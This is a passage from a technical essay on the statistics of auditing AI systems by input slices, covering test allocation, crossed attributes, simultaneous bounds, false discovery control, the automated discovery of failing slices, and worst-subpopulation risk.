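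*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that always putting the next test where this reduction is largest gives the best possible allocation at every budget. Apart from rounding, each slice gets tests in proportion to w_s σ_s, so large slices and slices with variable scores get the most.

The next table compares the three plans in the running example, assuming for Neyman allocation that the evaluator already knows the true failure rates.

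| Plan | Tests in the bad slice | Tests in each other slice | Standard error of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 | 103 | 0.254 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 0.238 points |
| Neyman | 152 | 97 | 0.236 points |

Here Neyman allocation happens to give the bad slice more tests than any other plan does, because the slice's failure rate is so high. If that slice's share were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, it would get only 8 tests. That is enough for estimating the pooled rate, which such a small slice hardly affects, but far too few to usefully bound the worst-slice failure rate, which does not depend on share. A slice that never fails has a standard deviation of zero, so it would get no tests, and the evaluator could not bound its failure rate below 100 percent.

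The evaluator also doesn't know the standard deviations before testing. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) calls the method impractical for this reason and uses it only as an ideal for comparison. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) had to predict the variances, and found that Neyman allocation greatly improved some estimates but sometimes did worse than the baseline. If the evaluator estimates the variances from a small pilot, any slice that passes all its pilot tests appears to need no more. Morikawa and colleagues found that simple plans based on small pilots could have more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation. Their method updates the variance estimates as results arrive. On a collection of online comments, its mean squared error was 7 to 14 percent lower than with equal allocation, a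 modest gain for a plan that neglects rare slices.

Giving every slice the same number of tests is a sensible default for bounding the worst slice's failure rate when the evaluator knows nothing about the rates. If no tests fail, this makes the largest bound as low as possible. If earlier tests suggest that some slices are closer to the tolerance, those slices should get more tests. With a tolerance of 10 percent, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a slice expected to fail 6 percent of the time four times as many tests as one expected to fail 2 percent of the time, because its margin is 4 percentage points instead of 8.

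### Crossing attributes

Lists grow fastest when an evaluator combines attributes. Six attributes with four values each, such as language, topic and length of prompt, give 4^6, or 4,096, cells. If all the cells were equally common, 2,000 random tests would leave about 61 percent of them empty. An evaluator who crosses fewer attributes at a time can count each test in several slices:

| Attributes crossed | Number of slices | Average tests per slice | Bound with no failures |
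|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 240 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 3,840 | 8 | 31% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.5 | none for most |

The slices in each of the first four rows overlap, but the largest bound is still valid. Crossing two attributes is feasible with this budget and would reveal many failures that neither attribute shows alone. Crossing four is close to useless because each cell would have so few tests. Real cells are not equally common, so the rare ones would have even fewer.

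The same problem occurs in much larger data sets. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compares how well two models rank patients by their risk of dying in hospital, using 50,650 admissions and 158 subgroups fixed in advance. It scores each subgroup using both the patients' death rate and the gap between the models. The highest score, 0.307, was for heart patients aged 80 or over, but that subgroup had too few patients for a firm conclusion. The models clearly differed in nine subgroups, but only one of those, heart patients of all ages (score 0.193), was large enough for adequate statistical power.

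Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how quickly this happens with people. They combine three yes-or-no attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives 2,592 subgroups before anyone adds age. They argue that a fairness measure for such small groups should meet three requirements:

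- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
- Consistent conceptualization: the measure must apply one idea of fairness throughout, without exceptions for small numbers of people.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not reward a developer for collecting less data or for making predictions that the developer knows are wrong.

They mainly criticize an earlier proposal by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap in performance by the group's share of the data. A model that is 85 percent accurate overall and 15 percent accurate for one group has a gap of 70 percentage points. The weighted gap is 0.7 points if that group makes up 1 percent of the data and 14 points if it makes up 20 percent. With a limit of 1 point, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data passes no matter how large its gap is. The weighting makes the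 measure possible to estimate with limited data, but only by discounting failures in small groups, as the pooled failure rate also does.

Himmelreich and colleagues instead test whether accuracy is at least some level c in every group. Their "pessimist's" measure is the highest c that the data establish for every group, so it works like certification. Their "optimist's" measure is the highest c that the data do not rule out for any group, which is like approving a system unless a test detects harm. Small samples raise the optimist's measure, so a developer could benefit from leaving a group untested.

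They checked whether this happens in practice on 18 data sets often used in fairness research. For each one, they found the subgroup that determined the measure and trained models on 10 percent of its records, then 20 percent, and so on. Both measures tended to rise as they added records. They take this as a sign that the optimist's measure does not discourage data collection.

That reading is too generous for an evaluator, because the extra records also went into training and could have improved the models. The researchers also measured accuracy on all the group's records, including those used for training. With a fixed system, more tests would on average bring the optimist's measure down towards the true accuracy. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a developer would want to pay for those tests.

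In three of the data sets, the subgroup that determined the pessimist's measure had one, two or six people, far too few for the normal approximation that both measures use. For the subgroup of one person, the measure gave a lower limit on accuracy of −10.6 percent.

### Who decides what goes on the list

The number of slices is partly a statistical choice, but somebody also has to decide which inputs deserve a slice. Barocas and colleagues point out that such choices affect both the results and people, including those whose data the evaluator uses. They want evaluators to document their choices and reasons.

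Kutzner and colleagues would let researchers choose attributes based on the decision the results will inform, which keeps the list short. They suggest crossing only the two or three most relevant attributes, when there are enough data. In their example, an electricity company wants to know who would charge an electric car at cheaper times of day. Whether a household has its own charging point is likely to matter more than the usual demographic categories. Kutzner and colleagues also warn that 30 respondents in a subgroup cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

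deVadoss, who would leave the choice to the regulator, describes a list drawn up after the results as gerrymandering. A regulator's list is the better arrangement when the developer benefits from a good result, because the developer may already know where the system fails. A regulator knows less about the product, though, and may miss an important slice that has nothing to do with legally protected groups. One solution is for the regulator to set a minimum list and let the developer add slices before testing but not remove any. The developer should pay separately for testing the added slices, so that they do not take tests from the required ones.

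Someone also has to decide how small a slice must be before the evaluator may leave it out. New York City requires yearly bias audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants. In its slides for auditors, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists the required comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Auditors may exclude any category with less than 2 percent of the data.

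A percentage is a poor way to set the minimum slice size. Two percent of 2,000 applicants is 40 people, too few for a precise estimate, but 2 percent of 100,000 is 2,000 people, which is enough. Himmelreich and colleagues base their measures on the absolute size of each group for this reason, and a group that looks small in the data may be large in the population. A minimum based on the number of available tests would exclude only slices that the evaluator can't measure. Even then, it is often better to collect more data on a small slice that matters. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that small or poorly understood subgroups may suffer harms that random testing rarely detects, so a rule that excludes them could exclude the worst slice.

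### Cells without tests

An evaluator can sometimes bound the failure rate of a cell with no tests of its own by using a larger slice that contains it. Suppose a slice passes 100 tests, so its failure rate is at most 3.0 percent. A cell that makes up a quarter of that slice can fail at most about 12 percent of the time, but a cell that makes up 2 percent of it could fail every time without pushing the slice's failure rate above 3.0 percent.

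The evaluator can also put all the leftover cells into a single slice called "other" and test that. If the slice passes 100 tests with no failures, the evaluator can say that these cells fail at most 3.0 percent of the time on average. A cell with a tenth of the slice's traffic could still fail 30 percent of the time.

If the evaluator leaves those cells out, the certificate covers only the other 96 percent of traffic. Even if every listed slice fails at most 5 percent of the time, the pooled failure rate could be as high as 8.8 percent (0.96 × 5 + 4), because the untested inputs might all fail. Kutzner and colleagues say that conclusions drawn from the aggregate cannot be applied to a subgroup without evidence from that subgroup, and that researchers should disclose any subgroup they could not check. An evaluator should therefore list the untested cells by name and give their combined share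 of traffic, instead of reporting that no failures were found in them.

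## Slices that overlap or were never listed

Testing each attribute separately can miss failures that occur only when two attributes combine. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a deliberately extreme example. Half of a population is male and half female, half of each sex is black and half white, and a system accepts only black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
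|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares acceptance rates by sex or race alone finds 50 percent for each group, even though the system rejects every black woman and every white man. Error rates by sex or race alone can hide similar disparities. If half the people in each combined group qualify, the system wrongly accepts 50 percent of unqualified men and 50 percent of unqualified black people, but 100 percent of unqualified black men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

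Listing every combination of attributes soon produces thousands of slices with almost no tests in each. An evaluator can instead define a family of slices by a rule, such as every combination of a few attributes or every range of prompt lengths. The slices in a family can overlap, and there may be infinitely many of them.

### Small slices and large families

Adding the same margin to every slice's observed failure rate is the simplest way to bound a whole family of slices, but small slices make that margin very large. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the observed accuracy in a group of one is always 0 or 100 percent. Even after four passes and no failures, the exact 95 percent upper bound on a slice's failure rate is 53 percent. A margin that wide would be far too wide for a slice with 1,000 tests, which needs only 0.3 percentage points if nothing fails.

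The weighting by share that Himmelreich and colleagues criticize avoids this problem. For failure rates, the condition that Kearns and colleagues use would be

w_s × |R_s − R| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is the largest weighted gap the auditor will accept. The product w_s R_s is the fraction of all inputs that belong to the slice and fail, so all N tests help to estimate it, however few of them fall in the slice. Its standard error is never more than 0.5/√N, or 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 tests. One margin can therefore cover large and small slices alike. But to get back to the slice's own failure rate, the evaluator has to divide by the share, and a margin of 1 point becomes 50 points for a slice with 2 percent of the traffic.

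An infinite family also has no finite K to use in the union bound. Learning theory replaces K with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. For example, the family of all ranges of prompt length has a VC dimension of 2. Given two prompts of different lengths, some range contains both, some range contains neither, and some range contains each one alone. Given three, no range contains the shortest and the longest without the one in between.

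A low VC dimension limits how many different slices the tests can tell apart. Ranges can pick out about 8 million different sets from 4,000 prompts, while unrestricted slices could pick out 2^4000. In the theorem that Kearns and colleagues use, the margin for the weighted gaps is of the order of

√((v ln N + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where v is the VC dimension of the family. (Their version adds a second VC dimension, because it also allows for choosing the model on the same data.) The term v ln N does the work that ln K does for a fixed list. With 4,000 prompts and all possible ranges it is 16.6, which is the logarithm of about 16 million. An infinite family thus costs about as much as a very long list, and the margin grows only with the square root of that logarithm.

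### Bounding every slice at once

General theorems of this kind give safe but wide margins. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead estimate the margin from the audit data. Their method also accounts for overlap between slices, which the union bound ignores.

They mostly describe lower bounds on performance. Reversed to give upper bounds on failure rates, the method has six steps:

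1. Compute each slice's observed share ŵ_s and observed failure rate r_s from the N audit tests.
2. Draw N tests at random from those same N tests, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the share w′_s and failure rate r′_s of every slice in the new sample, and from them the scaled deviation ŵ_s w′_s (r_s − r′_s) / c_s, where c_s is a scaling factor.
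4. Keep only the largest of these deviations over all the slices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and find the value t that 95 percent of the largest deviations do not exceed.
6. Set the upper bound for each slice at r_s + t c_s / ŵ_s².

The method relies on the new samples differing from the audit data roughly as the audit data differ from the population. Because t is based on the largest deviation across slices in each new sample, the bounds hold for all slices at once.

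The factor c_s determines how wide the margin is for small slices compared with large ones. If c_s is 1 for every slice, the margin grows with 1/ŵ_s², so a slice with 2 percent of the tests gets a margin 2,500 times as wide as the margin for the whole data set. In Cherian and Candès's example, those bounds were useless for all but the largest slices. They therefore use

c_s = σ × max(ŵ_s, p*)^(3/2)

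where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores and p* is a minimum size that the auditor chooses, such as 1 percent. For slices larger than p*, the margin becomes tσ/√ŵ_s, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, as an ordinary standard error does. Slices smaller than p* still get bounds, but their margins grow much faster. A slice with 0.5 percent of the tests gets a margin four times as wide as one with 1 percent, instead of 1.4 times. The cut-off is there because the rates of tiny slices are too erratic for the resampling to imitate.

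Cherian and Candès demonstrate the method on 4,000 simulated points. A model gives each point a set of predicted values that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The slices are the 1,275 intervals of the input variable with endpoints at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5. With 95 percent confidence, these sets contain the true value at least 80.2 percent of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0 percent on every interval of length 2.

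An evaluator who wanted a bound only for the worst interval could have used the largest of the ordinary bounds, without correction. Simultaneous bounds also let the evaluator choose any interval after seeing the results and quote its bound, provided that the interval belongs to a family of slices fixed beforehand.

The guarantee holds only in large samples, where the chance that any of the bounds is wrong approaches the permitted 5 percent. Cherian and Candès call the discrepancy in small samples minimal, but in one of their experiments with 200 observations, at least one bound was wrong almost twice as often as intended. All the bounds should have held in 90 percent of trials, but they did so in 81 percent in that experiment and 87 percent in another. With 1,600 observations, the figures were 88 and 91 percent.

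The method also works poorly when failures are rare. If an assistant passes every audit test, it also passes every test in any new sample drawn from them, so all the deviations are zero and the method gives no usable margin. For a short list of slices with few failures, exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction are safer.

### Flags and false alarms

Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee when they look for bad slices. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, sex and age (48 elsewhere in the paper). Their method flagged groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above the average. A false positive is a defendant who was rated high-risk but did not reoffend within two years. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants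 it flagged mainly the young.

These flags come with a limit of 10 percent on the false discovery rate, the average proportion of flags that are false. To achieve it, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor first computes a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of a result at least as bad if the slice's failure rate were exactly at the stated level. The auditor then sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

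k × α / K

and flags the first k slices. Here α (alpha) is the permitted false discovery rate.

With 20 slices and α = 0.10, the procedure flags a single suspicious slice only if its p-value is 0.005 or less, the same threshold as a Bonferroni correction at that level. If five slices are suspicious, each needs a p-value of only 0.025 or less, so the procedure helps most when many slices are bad. The running example has only one bad slice. It failed 8 of 40 tests, which gives a p-value of 0.042 against a failure rate of 10 percent, so the procedure would not flag it.

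The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not control the false discovery rate for every kind of overlap, but Cherian and Candès prove that it does in large samples for overlapping groups with 0-or-1 scores, if the auditor knows in advance what rate to compare the groups with. In their trials on income predictions, some of which did not meet that condition, the false discovery rate stayed well below 10 percent.

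A method for flagging slices can allow some false flags because they are less serious than false certificates. A false flag wastes an investigator's time, while a false certificate puts a failing slice into use. Certification also can't rely on the weaker guarantee, which controls only the false discovery rate. In the running example, an evaluator who certified all 20 slices at a tolerance of 10 percent would issue one false certificate, or 5 percent of the total. A method that did this every time would keep its false discovery rate below 10 percent, but its claim that every slice was acceptable would always be wrong.

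When slices overlap, the number of flagged slices can also be misleading. Cherian and Candès searched for groups in which a high-risk rating was less often correct than average and flagged three: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may well reflect one problem.

### Searching among the failures

To define a family, the evaluator still has to know which attributes matter. If nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, as with the chest drains in the X-rays, the evaluator has to look for something the failures have in common.

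Such a search amounts to finding a rule that predicts where the system will fail. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a family of groups is equivalent to a hard learning problem. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve it in every case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, but they are not guaranteed to find the worst slice.

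*Domino* first converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a space that also contains text, so that images with similar content lie close together. It then groups nearby images for which the model's predictions and the correct labels show a similar pattern. Finally, it uses the text in that space to describe each group in words.

More recent methods use language models to name the slices. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model describe the skill each test question requires, clusters questions with similar skills, and divides the clusters repeatedly until each contains a single question. The language model also summarises each cluster. In the resulting tree for MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 percent of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 percent of those that needed trigonometry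 to analyse geometric relationships.

EvalTree reports a cluster as a weakness if binomial tests find that its accuracy, and that of every sufficiently large subcluster, is significantly below a chosen threshold. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of clusters they test, and suggest choosing the threshold to allow for this. A full correction would be simple, because the tree depends only on the questions and not on which ones the model got wrong. A tree of 2,000 questions has at most 1,999 clusters with more than one question, so the evaluator could divide δ by 1,999. This is strict, but the arithmetic in the previous sections shows that dividing δ weakens the bounds far less than dividing the tests does. *Domino* uses the model's errors to form its groups, so dividing δ by the number of groups it returns would not be enough.

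Even a real pattern in the scores may not be a fault in the system. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a cluster of requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Whether the discovered slices are real

Most tests of these methods check whether they can find a slice that the researchers already know about. *Domino* used 1,235 test cases built from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, each with a model that did badly on at least one known slice. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and in others the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue. Its method found 36 percent of these known slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23 percent.

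Plumb, Johnson and colleagues used artificial images to train models with known blind spots in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). They found that the success of methods for finding blind spots depended on how many a model had and which features defined them. An evaluator of a real system knows neither, so a method's success rate on artificial cases is a poor guide to how many slices it has missed.

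A discovery method may also find a group of failures without revealing what the slice is. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different people who looked at the same group formed different hypotheses about what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched the description. This matters because an evaluator needs a description of a slice to collect more tests for it.

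Newer work still relies on known slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with *Domino* and others. For each known slice, it finds the discovered slice that matches best and counts how many of that slice's top ten examples belong to the known one. This score rewards a method for finding real slices but does not penalise it for reporting false ones. Zeng and colleagues use a fairer test. They plant ten weaknesses in simulated results and score both how many a method finds and how much of what it reports is correct. On this test, EvalTree did better than two older methods for most report lengths.

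False slices are very common. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it does something when given a certain kind of prompt. When they checked the reported patterns on new outputs, the methods had false discovery rates of 40 to 95 percent. One likely reason is that a language model can generalise from a few striking examples. A single failed prompt about tax, for instance, does not show that the system often fails on tax.

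### Separate data for searching and confirming

Even a careful search gives biased failure rates if the evaluator measures them on the data that suggested the slices. This is the winner's curse again, but a search can consider far more slices than any list. Suppose an assistant fails 1.38 percent of the time on every kind of prompt, and a program searches 1,000 candidate slices with 40 tests each. If the slices' results are independent, the chance that at least one slice shows 4 or more failures is about 89 percent. The program would then report a failure rate of at least 10 percent for that slice, more than seven times the true rate.

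The remedy is again to split the tests, search one part for slices, and measure their failure rates on the other, where the ordinary bounds apply. Any correction needs to cover only the slices the evaluator measures on the second part, even if the search considered thousands. Cherian and Candès recommend the same approach for flagging slices from an infinite family.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show the effect in *Measurement Under Selection*, using 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They searched half the questions for properties associated with errors, then checked those properties on the other half. Six properties passed both stages. The table gives the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.

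| Property | Search half | Confirmation half |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 points | +42 points |
| A combination of hard features | +44 points | +34 points |
| Long chain and misleading rows | +27 points | +42 points |
| Long chain and flattened layout | +27 points | +30 points |
| Needed rows placed late | −25 points | −30 points |

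The three largest differences all shrank and the three smallest grew, as one would expect if chance had exaggerated the largest ones. Five of the six properties involve long chains, so those five probably describe one weakness.

Splitting the data does not remove every false finding. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in another of their data sets so that no real pattern remained, their selection method still picked out at least one slice in 23 percent of trials, and at least one passed the confirmation half in 8.5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did better, at 4.6 and 1.4 percent. Repantis and colleagues' confirmation rule requires an observed difference of at least 10 points but does not test whether chance could explain it, so an evaluator should use a proper bound at this stage.

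The main drawback of splitting the tests is that each half has fewer of them. In the running example, suppose nobody has listed the bad slice. Half the budget is 1,000 prompts, of which about 20 come from that slice. Suppose also that the search proposes 20 slices, including the bad one, and the evaluator wants to flag any that fail more than 5 percent of the time, with a Bonferroni correction. If the other 1,000 prompts are also a random sample of traffic, the bad slice again gets about 20 of them, and the chance of flagging it is only about 20 percent. If the evaluator can instead collect 50 new prompts for each proposed slice, which also takes 1,000 tests, the chance rises to 69 percent. A clear description of the slice helps because it lets the evaluator choose the confirmation tests.

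Madras and colleagues do this with language models. They spend half the budget on search and divide the other half among the proposed patterns. Because those patterns may overlap in any way, they replace p-values with e-values, which resemble the wealth of the gambler in the betting bound. If a pattern is false, its e-value averages at most 1, so a large one is strong evidence that the pattern is real. The procedure flags the k patterns with the largest e-values if even the smallest of them is at least

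K / (k × α)

With 20 patterns and α = 0.10, confirming a single pattern requires an e-value of 200, and confirming five requires 40 each. This confirmation step lowered the false discovery rate to about 10 percent for every method tested, but the methods made 36 percent fewer true discoveries on average for the same budget. Some loss is unavoidable because the search gets only half the tests and weak patterns fail confirmation.

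Part of the loss comes from having to set K in advance. If the evaluator allows for 100 patterns but tests only 20, the required e-values are five times as high as they need to be. Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, which uses the number of patterns actually tested. In return, the search can use only a rough measure of the evidence for each pattern, and it must stop testing a pattern after a set number of rounds or once the evidence is strong enough. Among the methods they compared that guarantee a 10 percent limit, DISCO made the most true discoveries.

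### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a bad slice, even after a thorough search, is rarely enough evidence to conclude that none exists. Repantis and colleagues ran their method on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks and confirmed no pattern in either. They then simulated a property that was present in half the questions and raised the error rate from 40 to 55 percent. With samples of those sizes, the method confirmed it less than 10 percent of the time. The difference in error rates had to be about 36 points in one case and 46 in the other for the method to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it. Even differences that large would be harder to detect in a slice with only 2 percent of the questions.

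A search may find no bad slices even when some exist, especially when the data are limited, the search is weak or the properties used to define slices are poorly chosen. To rule out bad slices in a family, the evaluator needs upper bounds on the failure rates of all slices in the family, not just those the search returned.

The test set may also contain no prompts from some slices, so searching it can't reveal them. If a slice makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, a random sample of 2,000 prompts will include two from that slice on average, and has a 13.5 percent chance of including none.

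Taken literally, the developer's conclusion is false for any system that ever fails, because the inputs on which it fails are themselves a slice with a failure rate of 100 percent. Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. The evaluator therefore has to limit which slices count before evidence can support the claim. One way is to consider only a family of slices with a low VC dimension, which restricts the rules that define them. Another is to set a minimum share of inputs, which restricts only a slice's size and so can cover slices that nobody has thought to describe.

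## The worst subpopulation above a given size

An evaluator can set a minimum size for slices instead of listing them. This requires choosing a set of attributes, Z, and a minimum fraction of the inputs, a. For prompts, Z could be the language, topic and length. The worst-subpopulation risk, W_a, is the highest average failure rate over all subpopulations that are defined by Z and make up at least the fraction a of the inputs. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) develops a method for estimating W_a.

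A subpopulation in this sense can be much more arbitrary than a slice. It can combine long prompts in Hausa with short prompts about tax, or include a random half of the prompts in one language. Continuous attributes such as age or prompt length do not have to be divided into bands.

### The average over the worst fraction

The conditional failure rate μ(Z) is the probability that the system fails on an input with attributes Z. The worst subpopulation consists of the fraction a of inputs with the highest μ(Z). Swapping any of them for an input outside the group could not raise the group's average, and neither could adding more inputs, so W_a is the average of μ(Z) over this group. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and an investor might use it to measure the average loss on the worst 5 percent of days.

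In the running example, let Z be the slice label. With a = 2 percent, the worst subpopulation is the bad slice, so W_a is 20 percent. With a = 5 percent, it also has to include inputs from the good slices, equal to 3 percent of traffic:

W_a = (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.01) / 0.05 = 0.086

or 8.6 percent. The same number comes from a second formula, called the dual:

W_a = the minimum over η of [ η + E(max(μ(Z) − η, 0)) / a ]

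Here E is the average over all inputs and η (eta) is a cut-off. The best cut-off is the failure rate at the edge of the worst fraction, which is 1 percent in the example. It gives 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.19 / 0.05, or 8.6 percent again. Any other cut-off gives at least as much. For example, η = 5 percent gives 11 percent, and η = 0 gives 27.6 percent. The dual is useful because it replaces a search over infinitely many subpopulations with a search for one number.

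### What the attributes decide

The value of W_a depends heavily on what Z contains. In the extreme case, Z includes the outcome itself, meaning whether the system failed. Then μ(Z) is 1 for every failure and 0 for everything else, and the worst subpopulation is simply the set of failures, filled up with successes if there are too few. Its failure rate is

W_a = min(1, R/a)

With a = 2 percent, that is 0.0138 / 0.02, or 69 percent.

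| Minimum fraction a | Z is the slice label | Z includes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 2% | 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 1.38% | 1.38% |

The last column depends only on the pooled failure rate, so it would be the same for a system that failed 1.38 percent of the time in every slice. Using the full text of the prompt as Z causes the same problem if the system always answers a given prompt the same way, because the prompt then determines the outcome.

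Uninformative attributes cause the opposite problem. If Z is the day of the week and failures have nothing to do with the day, μ(Z) is always 1.38 percent, and so is W_a for every a. Adding an attribute to Z can raise W_a but never lower it, because Z can still define every subpopulation it could before. Li and colleagues describe a range of choices for Z, from a single attribute to the most conservative case, where Z contains both the input and the correct label.

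R/a is an upper limit on W_a for every choice of Z, because no attribute can separate failures from successes better than the outcome itself. This is the same limit as R/w_s for a slice with share a. With the earlier upper bound of about 1.9 percent on R, no subpopulation with at least 20 percent of the traffic fails more than about 9.5 percent of the time, whether or not anyone has listed it. For small subpopulations, the limit is as loose as it was for the bad slice.

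### Other meanings of "worst"

When Z is the slice label, W_a can't exceed R_max, the highest failure rate on the list. The two are equal if the worst slice's share is at least a. If its share is smaller, W_a mixes the slice with better inputs, which is how 20 percent became 8.6. A limit on W_a still gives a looser limit on a smaller slice:

R_s ≤ a W_a / w_s

In the example, knowing that W_a is 8.6 percent at a = 5 percent would limit the bad slice to 21.5 percent.

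Other measures use individual losses and no attributes. In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues bound quantile-based risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss. These include the mean, the median, the 80th percentile and the average loss over the worst 10 percent of cases. The evaluator first calculates a band that contains the whole distribution of losses with probability 1 − δ. The highest value the measure takes for any distribution inside the band is then an upper bound. Because the band covers the whole distribution at once, the evaluator can bound many such measures without a further correction.

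These measures can be informative when losses are graded, but they provide little information about 0-or-1 scores. With a failure rate of 1.38 percent, the 95th percentile of the loss is 0 and the 99th is 1. As in the outcome example, the average loss over the worst fraction a is min(1, R/a), where R is the failure rate.

Deng and colleagues also bound measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same loss. For 0-or-1 losses, it equals 1 − R. The assistant in the example would score 0.986 and a system that failed 10 percent of the time would score 0.90, so the better system looks more unequal. To learn whether failures fall on particular kinds of input, the evaluator has to apply such measures to failure rates by group or attribute.

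As a approaches zero, W_a approaches the highest conditional failure rate for any value of Z. If Z is the full prompt, this is the failure rate on the single worst prompt, which is 100 percent if any prompt always makes the system fail, however rare that prompt is. Random tests could easily miss such a prompt.

### Estimating the tail

The evaluator never observes μ(Z), only whether each test failed. If Z has many possible values, most of them occur once or not at all in the test set. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W_a in four steps:

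1. Split the tests into two parts. On the first, train a model to predict the loss from Z by minimizing the squared error. Its predictions are the fitted failure rates.
2. On the second part, put the fitted rates into the dual formula to get the average over the worst fraction a.
3. Correct for errors in the fit. Among the tests in the second part with the highest fitted rates, compare the actual losses with the fitted ones and add the average difference.
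4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the results. (The method also works with more than two parts.)

Suppose a = 5 percent and each part has 1,000 tests. The model picks out 50 tests in the second part as the worst. Their average fitted rate is 6 percent, but the assistant failed 5 of them, or 10 percent. The correction adds the 4-point difference to the fitted rate, so the estimate is 10 percent.

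The corrected estimate is essentially the observed failure rate among the tests that the model ranks worst. It has the same weakness as the earlier method of searching for slices on one half of the data and measuring them on the other. The 50 tests represent one subpopulation of the required size, while W_a is the highest failure rate of any such subpopulation, so if the model picks the wrong tests, the estimate will on average be too low. In the running example, a model that ranked the prompts no better than chance would give an estimate of about 1.38 percent, when the true value is 8.6 percent.

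The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021, had no correction, so any error in the fitted rates could carry over to the estimate, magnified by up to 1/a. With the correction in the 2024 version, the error of the estimate provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of tests, even if the error of the fitted rates shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n^(1/3). The estimate is also approximately normal in large samples, so the evaluator can calculate an ordinary confidence interval.

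That result has two drawbacks when failures are rare. Only about a × n tests fall in the worst fraction, or 40 out of 2,000 when a is 2 percent, and the normal approximation works badly for so few. The proof also assumes that the conditional failure rates are spread smoothly around the cut-off, but in the running example 98 percent of the traffic has exactly the same rate.

Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any sample size. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the error of the estimate from each part is at most

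(C B / a) × (√r + √(m ln(2/δ) / n)) + 2e / a

- B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for 0-or-1 scores, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.
- r measures how flexible the model for predicting the loss is. It falls as the number of tests grows.
- m is the number of parts.
- e is the distance between the true conditional failure rates and the best predictions that this type of model could make.

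The bound describes how the error behaves, but it is far too loose to use as a margin. With 2,000 tests, two parts, δ = 0.05 and a = 2 percent, the term with m is 50 × 0.061, which is more than 300 percentage points even if C = 1. Reducing that term to 5 points would take about 7.4 million tests.

A second bound replaces r with a comparison of prediction errors on the held-out tests. This helps when Z is an image or text and the model is a large neural network, because r would then be enormous. But the sampling term shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many tests. Both bounds also contain e, which the evaluator cannot observe. The method therefore gives a good estimate when the attributes and the model are well chosen, but it does not give an unconditional upper bound like the one 40 tests give for one listed slice.

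### A dispute over the correction

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria proposed a similar estimator in 2021, in *Evaluating model robustness and stability to dataset shift*. They also corrected for errors in the fitted rates, but estimated the cut-off η separately and kept it fixed. Li and colleagues instead recompute the best cut-off on the held-out tests.

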